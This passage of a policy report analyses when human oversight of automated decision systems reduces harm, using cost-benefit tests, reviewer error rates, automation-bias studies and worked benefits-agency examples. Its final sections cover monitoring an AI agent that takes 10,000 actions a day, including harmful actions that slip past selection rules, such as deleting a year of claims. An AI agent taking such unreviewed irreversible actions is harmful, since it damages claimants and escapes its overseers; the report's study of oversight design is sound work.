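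This makes the formula easier to apply, but it has the same weakness as relying on the state of the art, because a developer can follow an accepted procedure and still supply software that wrongly refuses too many people. Where no doctor can check the output, as with the tumour tool, the hospital may do better to confirm results with a biopsy, or not to use the tool for decisions that a biopsy cannot check.

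### Narrowing the use or not deploying

The GDPR training text gives the example of a hypothetical university whose software is poor at forecasting results for students from non-traditional backgrounds. It suggests that staff could make those forecasts themselves, especially if there are few such students. This is a limit on the software's use, although it resembles human review, because staff would replace the software's forecasts with their own rather than check them.

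The benefits agency could do something similar. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals remaining each year after measure A come from 10,000 claims with foreign payslips. Officials could decide those claims without the software for an extra $600,000 a year and would wrongly refuse 50. This would prevent 550 wrongful refusals, worth $825,000, so the change is required even under the plain cost-benefit test. The remaining 450 wrongful refusals a year are below the threshold, so the software's other refusals need no reviewer.

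The officials' 50 mistakes belong in that calculation. HSE makes the same correction when a safety measure moves a hazard to other people. For example, a ventilation system that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but may harm people outside, so HSE subtracts the added harm from the benefit.

It is harder to say whether not deploying the software counts as one of the other measures. Not deploying it is always technically feasible and removes all the harm it would do. But if a feasibility standard counted this as a measure, no risk would ever call for a reviewer, because no significant risk would be allowed to arise. A feasibility standard therefore has to take the system's purpose as given. HSE does something similar in rare cases. If a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a design, HSE will not reject the design, but asks how far the business can reduce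 its risks.

Whether to deploy a system is a separate decision from any assessment that takes its purpose as given. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a system can remain too dangerous for its benefits even after its provider has managed the risks as well as possible. Under HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. Software that guesses from a claimant's face whether they are lying may not be worth deploying even if its provider has taken every feasible measure, though software that decides housing benefit may be.

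### Whose costs count

HSE counts the safety benefits to everyone, but only the costs to the organisation that has the duty. The organisation may count installation, operation, training, maintenance and unavoidable shutdowns, but it must subtract any savings and leave out luxuries. Its ability to pay is irrelevant. By the same logic, the provider of the benefits software could count the cost of retraining its model, but not the cost of a new data centre that it wanted anyway.

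Fraser and Bello y Villarino also count what the public loses when a safeguard makes a system less useful. They borrow an example from ISO's guidance on medical devices, in which reducing the power of an electrosurgical tool makes it safer but also stops it from working. The difference can decide a case. Suppose measure B would delay all 100,000 decisions by a week, at an inconvenience worth $10 to each claimant. If that $1 million counts, the ratio becomes

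($0.9m + $1m) ÷ $0.6m = 3.2,

and measure B is no longer due at a factor of three. If only the provider's costs count, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the measure is due. Losses to claimants should count in principle, since the assessment exists to protect them. But the provider gains from exaggerating them, so it should have to show that they are real, for example by asking claimants whether they would accept a week's delay for fewer mistakes.

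Whether a measure is required also depends on how many agencies use the software. If five agencies of the same size use it and one round of retraining works for all of them, measure B prevents 2,000 wrongful refusals, a benefit of $3 million, for the same $0.9 million, so it passes even the plain cost-benefit test. If one payroll link could also serve all five, measure C would have a ratio of 1.3 and would be required under the gross disproportion test. An agency that assesses only its own claims would miss both results.

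This favours doing the calculation at the provider's level whenever a repair helps every buyer. Htin reaches a similar conclusion from the principle in law and economics that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can build explanations into a model once, but without them every organisation that uses the model has to pay for more laborious oversight.

A company that counted only its own losses would do far too little. Suppose one wrongly refused household in 50 sues and wins $1,500. The average mistake then costs the company $30, and measure A, which costs $400,000, seems to save only $30,000. Hand's formula avoids this error because L includes losses to other people, but people filling in an internal risk assessment can easily make it if the form is about risks to the business.

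### Whether a rights violation can have a price

In HSE's checklist, preventing a death is worth £1,336,800 and preventing a serious injury £20,500, in 2003 prices. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* supports wider use of such monetary values. It argues that they make decisions more consistent, increasing protection in some areas and limiting it where the benefits do not justify the costs. An agency that refuses to set a price still has to choose, because $5 million spent on a payroll link cannot also be spent on housing.

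The $1,500 loss in the claims example is an average, which hides the most serious cases. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 wrongly refused households are evicted and lose $20,000 each, while the other 1,900 lose about $526 each, so the total is still $3 million. If measure C protects 80 of the evicted households and 420 of the others, it prevents losses of about $1.8 million. Its ratio then falls from 6.7 to about 2.7, so the measure is now required at a factor of three.

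British law has a precedent for considering the particular victim. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (vLex), a garage worker with only one good eye lost his sight after his employer gave him no goggles. Lord Justice Asquith, who also formulated the gross disproportion test, had held in the lower court that a greater likelihood of injury matters but graver consequences do not. A member of the House of Lords rejected that distinction as having no basis in authority or logic. An agency that knows a claimant has an eviction notice should likewise not treat that claimant's loss as average.

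Better average results do not solve the problem for harms such as discrimination. Back pay can replace a family's lost income, but the software still treated them worse because of where they were born. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider judgements about such harms political. They doubt that technical standards bodies, which consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, have the legitimacy to make them. They want affected groups to take part, and a regulator with political legitimacy to give guidance.

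A workable compromise is to price the losses that money can repair and treat legal prohibitions as limits. HSE takes this approach to safety, where an organisation cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty. If the 600 wrongful refusals left by measures A and B fell mainly on immigrants in breach of equality law, the agency could not defend them by citing the cost of measure C. These limits are not always clear-cut. In Europe, a rule that happens to disadvantage one group can be lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Some weighing is therefore still needed, but a court does it, under a test that starts from the right not to be discriminated against.

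### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations require an estimate of how often the system will fail, and there may be little data to base one on for new AI systems. Htin would require deployers to report major failures and near misses to a central database, so that recurring failures become risks that everyone must foresee. Without such data, Htin warns, courts tend to infer from an accident that somebody must have been careless. Insurers could also help, because a firm has a reason to adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums, even if the firm has no reliable estimate of its own.

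A small trial gives less reassurance than it appears to. Suppose the agency tests its software on 300 randomly chosen past claims and finds no wrongful refusals. Software that wrongly refused 1 per cent of all claims would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

One per cent of 100,000 claims a year is 1,000 households, twice the number that counts as significant. To rule out 500 affected households with the same confidence, the agency would need about 600 test claims without a mistake. For a small group such as foster carers, there may never be enough past claims to test.

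HSE expects organisations to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. In its example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values eliminating that risk over 25 years at £9,283, or about £93,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. The probability is hard to check, and if the explosion were ten times as likely as estimated, the company might have to spend about £930,000.

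The same caution applies to measure C. Its ratio of 6.7 is a little more than twice the factor of three. HSE notes that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a measure that fails by less than this margin has not clearly failed. Although the table seems to rule out measure C, the provider cannot be confident that the measure is unreasonable unless it has used the most cautious plausible figures.

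Fraser and Bello y Villarino would resolve such doubts in favour of precaution. They think a disproportion factor that rises with the risk suits AI because it creates some unlikely but very grave risks. Under a leftover-risk rule, a risk would then count as unmitigated until there is decent evidence that the measures work, so poor data would lead to human review. The agency can often reduce the uncertainty cheaply by having the software process a few thousand claims while officials decide them independently, then comparing the results before any refusal takes effect.

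## Whether adding a person reduces the remaining risk

A leftover-risk rule requires human oversight when a significant risk remains after every other reasonable measure. The person will correct some of the system's wrong outputs but also change some right ones to wrong ones, so the risk falls only if the corrections prevent more harm than the new mistakes cause. Green criticized many oversight policies for assuming that adding a person reduces risk.

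### Corrections and new mistakes

Three figures determine the result. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the benefits software proposes 10,000 refusals a year and 1 per cent of them are wrong. An official who reads them all catches 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones:

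10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 60 errors corrected;

10,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 198 errors created.

The software alone would have made 100 mistakes. With the official the total is 238, because 40 wrong refusals remain and 198 people receive money they are not entitled to. The official does not look careless, since they leave 98 per cent of the correct refusals alone. But there are so many correct refusals that overturning 2 per cent of them adds more mistakes than the 60 the official corrects. To break even, the official could overturn no more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct refusals.

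A simple count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error does more harm than a wrongful override, review can reduce total harm while increasing the number of mistakes. In this example, the official corrects 60 errors and introduces 198, so review reduces total harm if a missed error is more than 198 ÷ 60 = 3.3 times as harmful as a wrongful override. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a household $1,500 and a wrongly paid claim costs the agency $1,000. The official then prevents $90,000 in losses and causes $198,000. If each wrong refusal would instead make a family lose its home, a loss of $20,000, the official prevents $1.2 million in losses and still causes $198,000.

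The catch rate is not enough to judge a reviewer by, since an official who overturned every refusal would catch every mistaken one. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers clues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. Someone who acts on weaker evidence catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Suppose managers tell officials to be more suspicious, and the catch rate rises to 80 per cent while the false override rate rises to 6 per cent. The officials correct 20 more errors and create 396 more, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 20 times as much harm as a wrongful override. Giving officials better information is a safer way to improve review. If the screen shows the original payslip next to the software's reading of it, officials may catch more mistakes without overturning more correct decisions.

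### Why rare errors are the hard case

The same reviewer does less good as the software improves. The table keeps the catch rate at 60 per cent and the false override rate at 2 per cent. Review reduces harm only if a missed error is worse than a wrongful override by more than the factor in the last column.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors corrected | Errors created | Break-even cost ratio |
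|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 200 | 33 |

When software makes fewer errors, a reviewer has less to correct but can still spoil about as many right outputs. Review can still be worthwhile if the rare error is disastrous. Halting a chemical plant for a day over a false alarm is expensive, but an explosion could easily cost more than 33 times as much, so an operator who can stop the plant is worth having even if most stops are unnecessary. For routine loans, wrongly changing a decision may do about as much damage as missing a mistake, so a person who reviews the decisions of very accurate software will usually make the results worse.

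The table also overstates how well the reviewer performs, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If the catch rate fell to 20 per cent in the last row, the official would correct two errors and create 200, and the break-even ratio would rise to 100.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can measure the net effect of both rates by comparing how well people, an AI system and the two together perform the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

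People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The second result is more worrying for anyone planning to have officials check accurate software.

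One experiment in the collection shows the contrast between tasks while keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so adding people raised the number of errors from 27 to 31 in every 100 answers. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help, so adding them cut the errors from 27 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an agency should check whether its officials outperform the software on the kind of file it plans to send them.

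The evidence on newer systems is similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and summarise experiments with generative AI, and they will keep adding new ones. By 26 October 2026, the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

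The pattern held in an almost entirely new set of studies, which suggests it is not limited to older AI. However, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and the experiments varied so widely that the average is a poor predictor for any one workplace. The collection also contains only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it probably includes few studies of the newest models.

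When an experiment measures accuracy, every mistake counts equally, so a reviewer who prevented one eviction but caused five small overpayments would get a lower score. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was also wrong 27 per cent of the time. An official who checks software with an error rate of 1 per cent has far fewer mistakes to find, so the bird result does not show how well that official would do.

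In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea for further experiments to test, since other features of those studies might explain it. Sterz and colleagues describe another promising method, in which the system proposes a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people had to choose from the list, a restriction that limits how much a reviewer can worsen the result.

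### Errors that reviewers miss

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors a human reviewer catches. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, includes the idea that automation leaves human judgement unchanged in its list of assumptions about oversight that often prove false. The briefing describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

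An agency therefore cannot use an official's accuracy without the software to estimate what share of the software's mistakes the official will catch. Someone who would decide 90 per cent of files correctly alone may accept many of those mistakes after seeing the software's answer.

Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work, so automation bias need not be a sign of laziness. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues also consider oversight ineffective if the work, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however good the person's intentions. The safety driver in the Uber crash was an extreme case, but a more diligent driver would have had the same dull job.

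Seeing the system's answer first can also influence how a reviewer reads the file. A judge who sees a high risk score before considering the case tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output only after the person has reached a view, or making people pause to think about the case before they decide. The enforced pause seems to partly reduce the effect, but people like the system less. At the benefits agency, officials who decided first would also have to read each file in full, which takes longer than approving a draft.

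Some errors go unnoticed because nothing prompts anyone to look. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations. The system may have no mechanism to do so, or it may register no uncertainty about a wrong answer. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British health service offered to patients, sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A doctor on standby would have been little use to a patient whose case the system did not flag.

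Because automation reduces people's practice, a measured catch rate also stays valid for only a limited time. A rate measured among officials who spent years deciding claims by hand may not hold for their successors, who have only checked the software.

People who often agree with a system are not necessarily showing automation bias, because they would also agree often with a system that was usually right. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers often followed the rating when deciding on custody or rehabilitation. Testing that claim requires knowing which ratings were wrong and counting how many of those the officers accepted.

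### Errors that reviewers notice but let stand

A reviewer may spot a mistake but have no power to correct it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so it could not correct any faults its members found.

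Others can overrule the system but are afraid to, especially if it might later turn out to have been right. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who suspects the AI has missed something would then have a legal reason to keep quiet.

Holding reviewers accountable can make their oversight more or less effective. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their conduct to pay closer attention. But if an official has to file a report after every override and none after an approval, approving is easier. Gaube and colleagues point out that managers can add to the pressure with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A recruiter who has to pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that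 the two duties conflict.

Reluctance to override lowers the false override rate as well as the catch rate. If the official in the first example acted on only half of their objections, right or wrong, they would correct 30 errors and create 99. Total mistakes would fall from 238 to 169. But if each wrong refusal cost a family $20,000, the official's reluctance would add $600,000 in losses to families and save the agency only $99,000. An agency that wants to know whether its officials are timid has to ask them which outputs they doubted but let through, because a low override rate could also mean that the software is good.

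### Reviewers' own biases

Lawmakers often expect a person to stop a system from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. In one task, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In another, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to repay. The researchers then trained AI tools to predict who would do well, with a "generic" version that used gender and nationality and a "fair" version that left them out.

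In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair tool's advice and 477 had the generic tool's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both tools at the same low rate. Even when the tool graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The advice still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italians,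 while the fair tool did not reduce bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. As they note, people overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices just as strongly among people who had no AI, so the tools neither strengthened nor restrained the professionals' prejudices. In the Commission's summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) judges that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

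The experiment gave reviewers little chance to show what else they could contribute. They saw the same six characteristics that the generic tool used, such as age and income, and could not interview anyone or call a former employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they could assess an applicant's particular situation better than AI could, which the experiment did not test. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first, so an employer that wants reviewers to prevent discrimination has to make that part of the job.

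Researchers at the University of Washington found people more willing to follow biased advice than the European study did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal qualifications, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. When the advice was biased, their choices mirrored the bias. The equal qualifications may explain part of the difference from the European result, because participants could use the advice to choose between candidates they could not otherwise separate.

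An average catch rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose that immigrants and people born in the country receive equal numbers of wrong refusals, and officials catch 40 per cent of those given to immigrants and 80 per cent of the rest. The overall catch rate is 60 per cent, but a wrongly refused immigrant is three times as likely to stay refused as a wrongly refused person born in the country. An agency therefore needs both rates for each group as well as overall.

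### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an official who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a wrong refusal is not morally responsible for it, which is a useful reply to an agency that blames the person who signed. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

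Gaube and colleagues break the task down further into three preconditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The examples in the table apply these preconditions to the benefits agency.

| Precondition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The signs of an error reach the person in time | The screen leaves out the payslip that the software misread |
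| Information detection | The person can pick those signs out | The one useful warning sits among 30 others |
| Information interpretation | The person judges correctly what the signs mean | An official takes a high confidence score as proof of a correct reading |
| Oversight capability | The person has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Only a manager can cancel a refusal |
| Intervention feasibility | An action that deals with the risk is available in practice | Cancelling takes two days, but the letter goes out tonight |

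Several of these failed together in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. An automated system called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training, and hesitated or struggled to override it. EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but it also says the pilots had come to distrust the system. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped much, because they lacked knowledge of what the system was doing and how to stop it.

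Adding people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that divided responsibility would lead neither to act. They recommend defining the overseers' roles more clearly.

They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the system together outperform either alone. A reviewer who is useful for taking over from a failed system can still be useless for detecting and overriding its errors.

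Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the setting. That is reasonable in a general account, but an assessor needs a yes or no, which requires measuring how well the reviewer performs. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a reviewer performs badly.

### What a test can measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of checking human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that training took place, that the overseer was warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss most mistakes. In the second, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override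 correctly. Such a test can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a refusal. It needs people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

The benefits agency could test a reviewer on 1,000 old refusals, 100 of them wrong and 900 right. Experienced officials would first settle the correct answers without seeing the software's decisions. Suppose the reviewer then catches 60 of the wrong refusals and overturns 18 of the right ones. With a sample of this size, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 50 to 69 per cent, and the best estimate of the false override rate is 2 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. If the software's real error rate is 1 per cent, a missed error has to do between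 about two and six times as much harm as a wrongful override before review reduces total harm. That range is precise enough to approve review for families facing eviction, but not for refusals where a mistake does only three or four times as much harm as an overpayment.

A test like this probably overstates the catch rate, because one in ten of the test files is wrong, far more than in daily work, and officials know they are being watched. The agency could get a more realistic figure by adding known mistakes to the ordinary queue at a low rate and blocking those letters from going out. It should also include refusals it has verified as correct, because planted mistakes alone can't be used to measure the false override rate.

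Some requirements are hard to score. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so there may be no agreed answer to mark a reviewer against. It is also hard to establish whether someone "remains aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts it, but behaviour is easier to observe. The agency could have some officials decide a set of files with the software's wrong answers on the screen and others decide the same files without them. The difference in error rates would show how much the software misleads officials, whatever they say about their own awareness.

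The paper also warns that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Setting the pass mark before the test helps prevent this. How often to repeat a test is not settled, but it makes sense to do so after a software update or a change of staff, because either can change all three figures in the formula. Small businesses may be unable to afford such tests. For them, evidence from a provider that has tested reviewers at similar firms is better than a checklist, though weaker than a test of their own staff.

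### Systems that outperform their reviewers

Human oversight is hardest to justify as a way to correct errors when the system is better at the task than the person checking it. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis, in the journal Science. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system works through a case in steps by simulating a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in.

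*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains how the simulated cases work. The researchers turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The physician or the AI asks questions, orders tests, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and reveals information in response.

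The AI diagnosed 83 per cent of these very hard cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 22 per cent correctly without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

On these figures, the AI is right in 80 of 100 emergency cases and wrong in 20, so review reduces errors only if the share of wrong diagnoses the doctor corrects is more than four times the share of right diagnoses the doctor spoils. A doctor who corrects 40 per cent of the errors must spoil fewer than 10 per cent of the right diagnoses. If a doctor who would get 47 of the 100 cases right alone overrules the AI whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 80 to 47 per cent, because the doctor's own diagnosis is always the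 final one. This doctor spoils at least 33 right diagnoses and can correct at most 20 wrong ones.

Disagreement by itself is therefore a poor reason to override a much better system. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result, but only with some way of telling which of the AI's answers are wrong.

The reported scores compare the AI working alone with physicians working alone, so they do not measure how often a physician reviewing the AI's diagnosis would catch its mistakes. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). 박 reports a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would usually handle cases this hard in a hospital. Specialists might catch more of the AI's mistakes.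 Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer these questions if it compares doctors who use the system with the system alone.

A reviewer can most plausibly help by adding a fact that the system lacks. In the simulation, the relevant findings were in a file and were provided when someone asked, but a real patient may hide how much they drink, or describe a pain differently once a relative has left the room. A doctor who learns this has a reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis even if the AI is better at diagnosis. Gaudeul and colleagues make the related recommendation that systems let users add relevant information instead of only approving or rejecting what the AI proposes. The doctor could then enter the new fact and have the system reconsider the case, which would use the doctor's knowledge while keeping the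 system's greater accuracy.

The benefits agency could apply the same idea to its 100 wrong refusals. Suppose 40 of them are wrong because the file is missing a fact, such as the closure of the claimant's employer last week. Officials phone the claimants and may overturn a refusal only if they can document a new fact. They correct 30 of the 40 and wrongly overturn 0.1 per cent of the correct refusals, or about 10, so the total falls from 100 mistakes to 80. The official in the first example corrected 60 wrong refusals but raised the total to 238 mistakes. That broader review still prevents more harm when families are about to lose their homes, because it corrects twice as many wrong refusals and the extra overpayments do far less harm than the evictions.

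## Choosing where and how a person intervenes

Once an assessment requires human involvement, the benefits agency still has to decide when an official sees a case and what the official can do. The official could approve each refusal before the letter goes out, watch the system and stop it if something goes wrong, check a sample afterwards, or hear appeals. For the most serious decisions, two officials could check the same case. These designs differ greatly in cost, and one that suits one kind of risk can be nearly useless for another.

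### Five designs for the same 10,000 refusals

Suppose the software issues 10,000 refusals a year and 50 of them are wrong. An official takes half an hour to review each file and catches 60 per cent of the mistakes. Monitoring takes an hour each working day. Ten of the wrongly refused households appeal, along with 300 others. Each appeal takes an hour, and officials correct eight of the ten mistakes because the claimants point them out. On these invented figures, the designs compare as follows.

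| Design | Risks it suits | Hours a year | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Harm that is hard to reverse, where the decision can wait | 5,000 | 30 |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Fast systems, and faults that affect many cases at once | 250 | Few or none |
| Review of a 5 per cent sample | Frequent decisions that are easy to reverse | 250 | 1 or 2 |
| Review on appeal | Reversible harm that the affected person can recognise | 310 | 8 |
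| Two reviewers | Rare, grave decisions that are hard to reverse | 10,000 | Up to 42 |

When an official must approve a decision before it takes effect, they can catch a mistake before it harms a family, so this approach suits refusals that could lead to eviction. It is also slow, and its failures are hard to notice, because officials who receive files faster than they can read them keep signing without reading.

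Monitoring does little about ordinary mistakes, which occur here about once every five working days and look like any other refusal, but it is much better at limiting the harm from a sudden fault. The software issues 40 refusals each working day, so an update that made 20 per cent of them wrong would harm eight households a day. An official who noticed after two days would limit the harm to 16 households, while a monthly report would reveal the fault only after about 160 had been harmed. Monitoring fails when harm happens faster than the person watching can respond. It also fails when stopping the system causes harm, so the agency's stop button should suspend refusals without freezing payments.

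A sample mainly measures how well the software works. It leaves 95 per cent of the mistakes uncorrected unless the agency uses what it finds to reopen similar cases. It is also a weak test for rare errors. If the number of wrong refusals doubled from 50 to 100, the expected number in the sample would rise only from 2.5 to 5, a difference that chance alone could produce.

Appeals take the fewest hours per correction, about 39, compared with 167 for approval. But 40 of the 50 wrongly refused households never appeal, and they may be the ones who understand the letter least. An appeal also comes after the refusal, so it protects a family's home only if the agency keeps paying until it has heard the case.

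Two officials who work independently would together miss 16 per cent of the mistakes (0.4 × 0.4), which gives the table's figure of 42 corrections. The second official adds 12 corrections but takes another 5,000 hours. If that official sees a colleague's signature first and relies on it, the gain could shrink to almost nothing. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches therefore requires separate checks. When either official can block a refusal, the pair will also block more correct refusals.

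An agency can combine these designs. If 500 refusals a year concern households at risk of eviction, a person would need 250 hours a year to approve them in advance. The agency could then review a sample of the rest and allow appeals against all of them.

### An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day

Staffing is harder when the software is an agent that carries out a task through a long series of its own steps. Suppose the agency's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as opening files, updating records and sending letters, and an official needs two minutes to review each one:

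10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.

That is about 42 eight-hour shifts a day if nobody takes a break. With ten minutes off in every hour, an official reviews 25 actions an hour instead of 30, and the agency needs 50 shifts a day.

If the agency sends only the riskiest 3 per cent to a person, officials review 300 actions in 10 hours. Safety then depends on the rule that selects those 300. Suppose 100 of the day's actions are harmful, the rule selects 80 of them, and officials catch 75 per cent of the harmful actions they see:

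100 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 harmful actions stopped.

Officials approved 20 of the 40 harmful actions that go through and never saw the other 20. Training can help with the first group but not the second. Because the second group doesn't appear in the officials' records, the agency has to look for it among the actions the rule did not select. Checking a random 1 per cent of those actions takes a little over three hours a day and would include one of the missed harmful actions about every five days.

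Sending officials more actions to review could mean they stop fewer harmful ones. Suppose the agency sends them 10 per cent of all actions, which takes 33 hours to review and includes 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The share of harmful actions in the queue falls from 27 per cent to under 10 per cent. If officials grow used to harmless requests and their catch rate drops to 60 per cent, they stop 57 harmful actions, three fewer than before, while doing more than three times the work. Sending more actions helps only if the catch rate stays above about 63 per cent.

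Hiring more officials reduces each person's workload and tiredness, but everyone still sees mostly harmless requests and has less reason to expect a harmful one. A better selection rule reduces both the workload and the share of harmless requests.

The rule also has to account for how bad a mistake would be. The 20 harmful actions that nobody sees might only misfile letters, or one of them might delete a year of claims. A rule based on the agent's own confidence is especially risky, because the agent can be confident and wrong. The agency would be safer sending an official every action it cannot undo, however low the risk score, and using the score to decide which other actions to send.

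### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

Singapore has published detailed guidance on this choice in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA is the government body responsible for the information technology and media sectors. It published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale, and recommends that organisations define the points at which an agent needs approval. These can include:

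- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that users want to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain sum.

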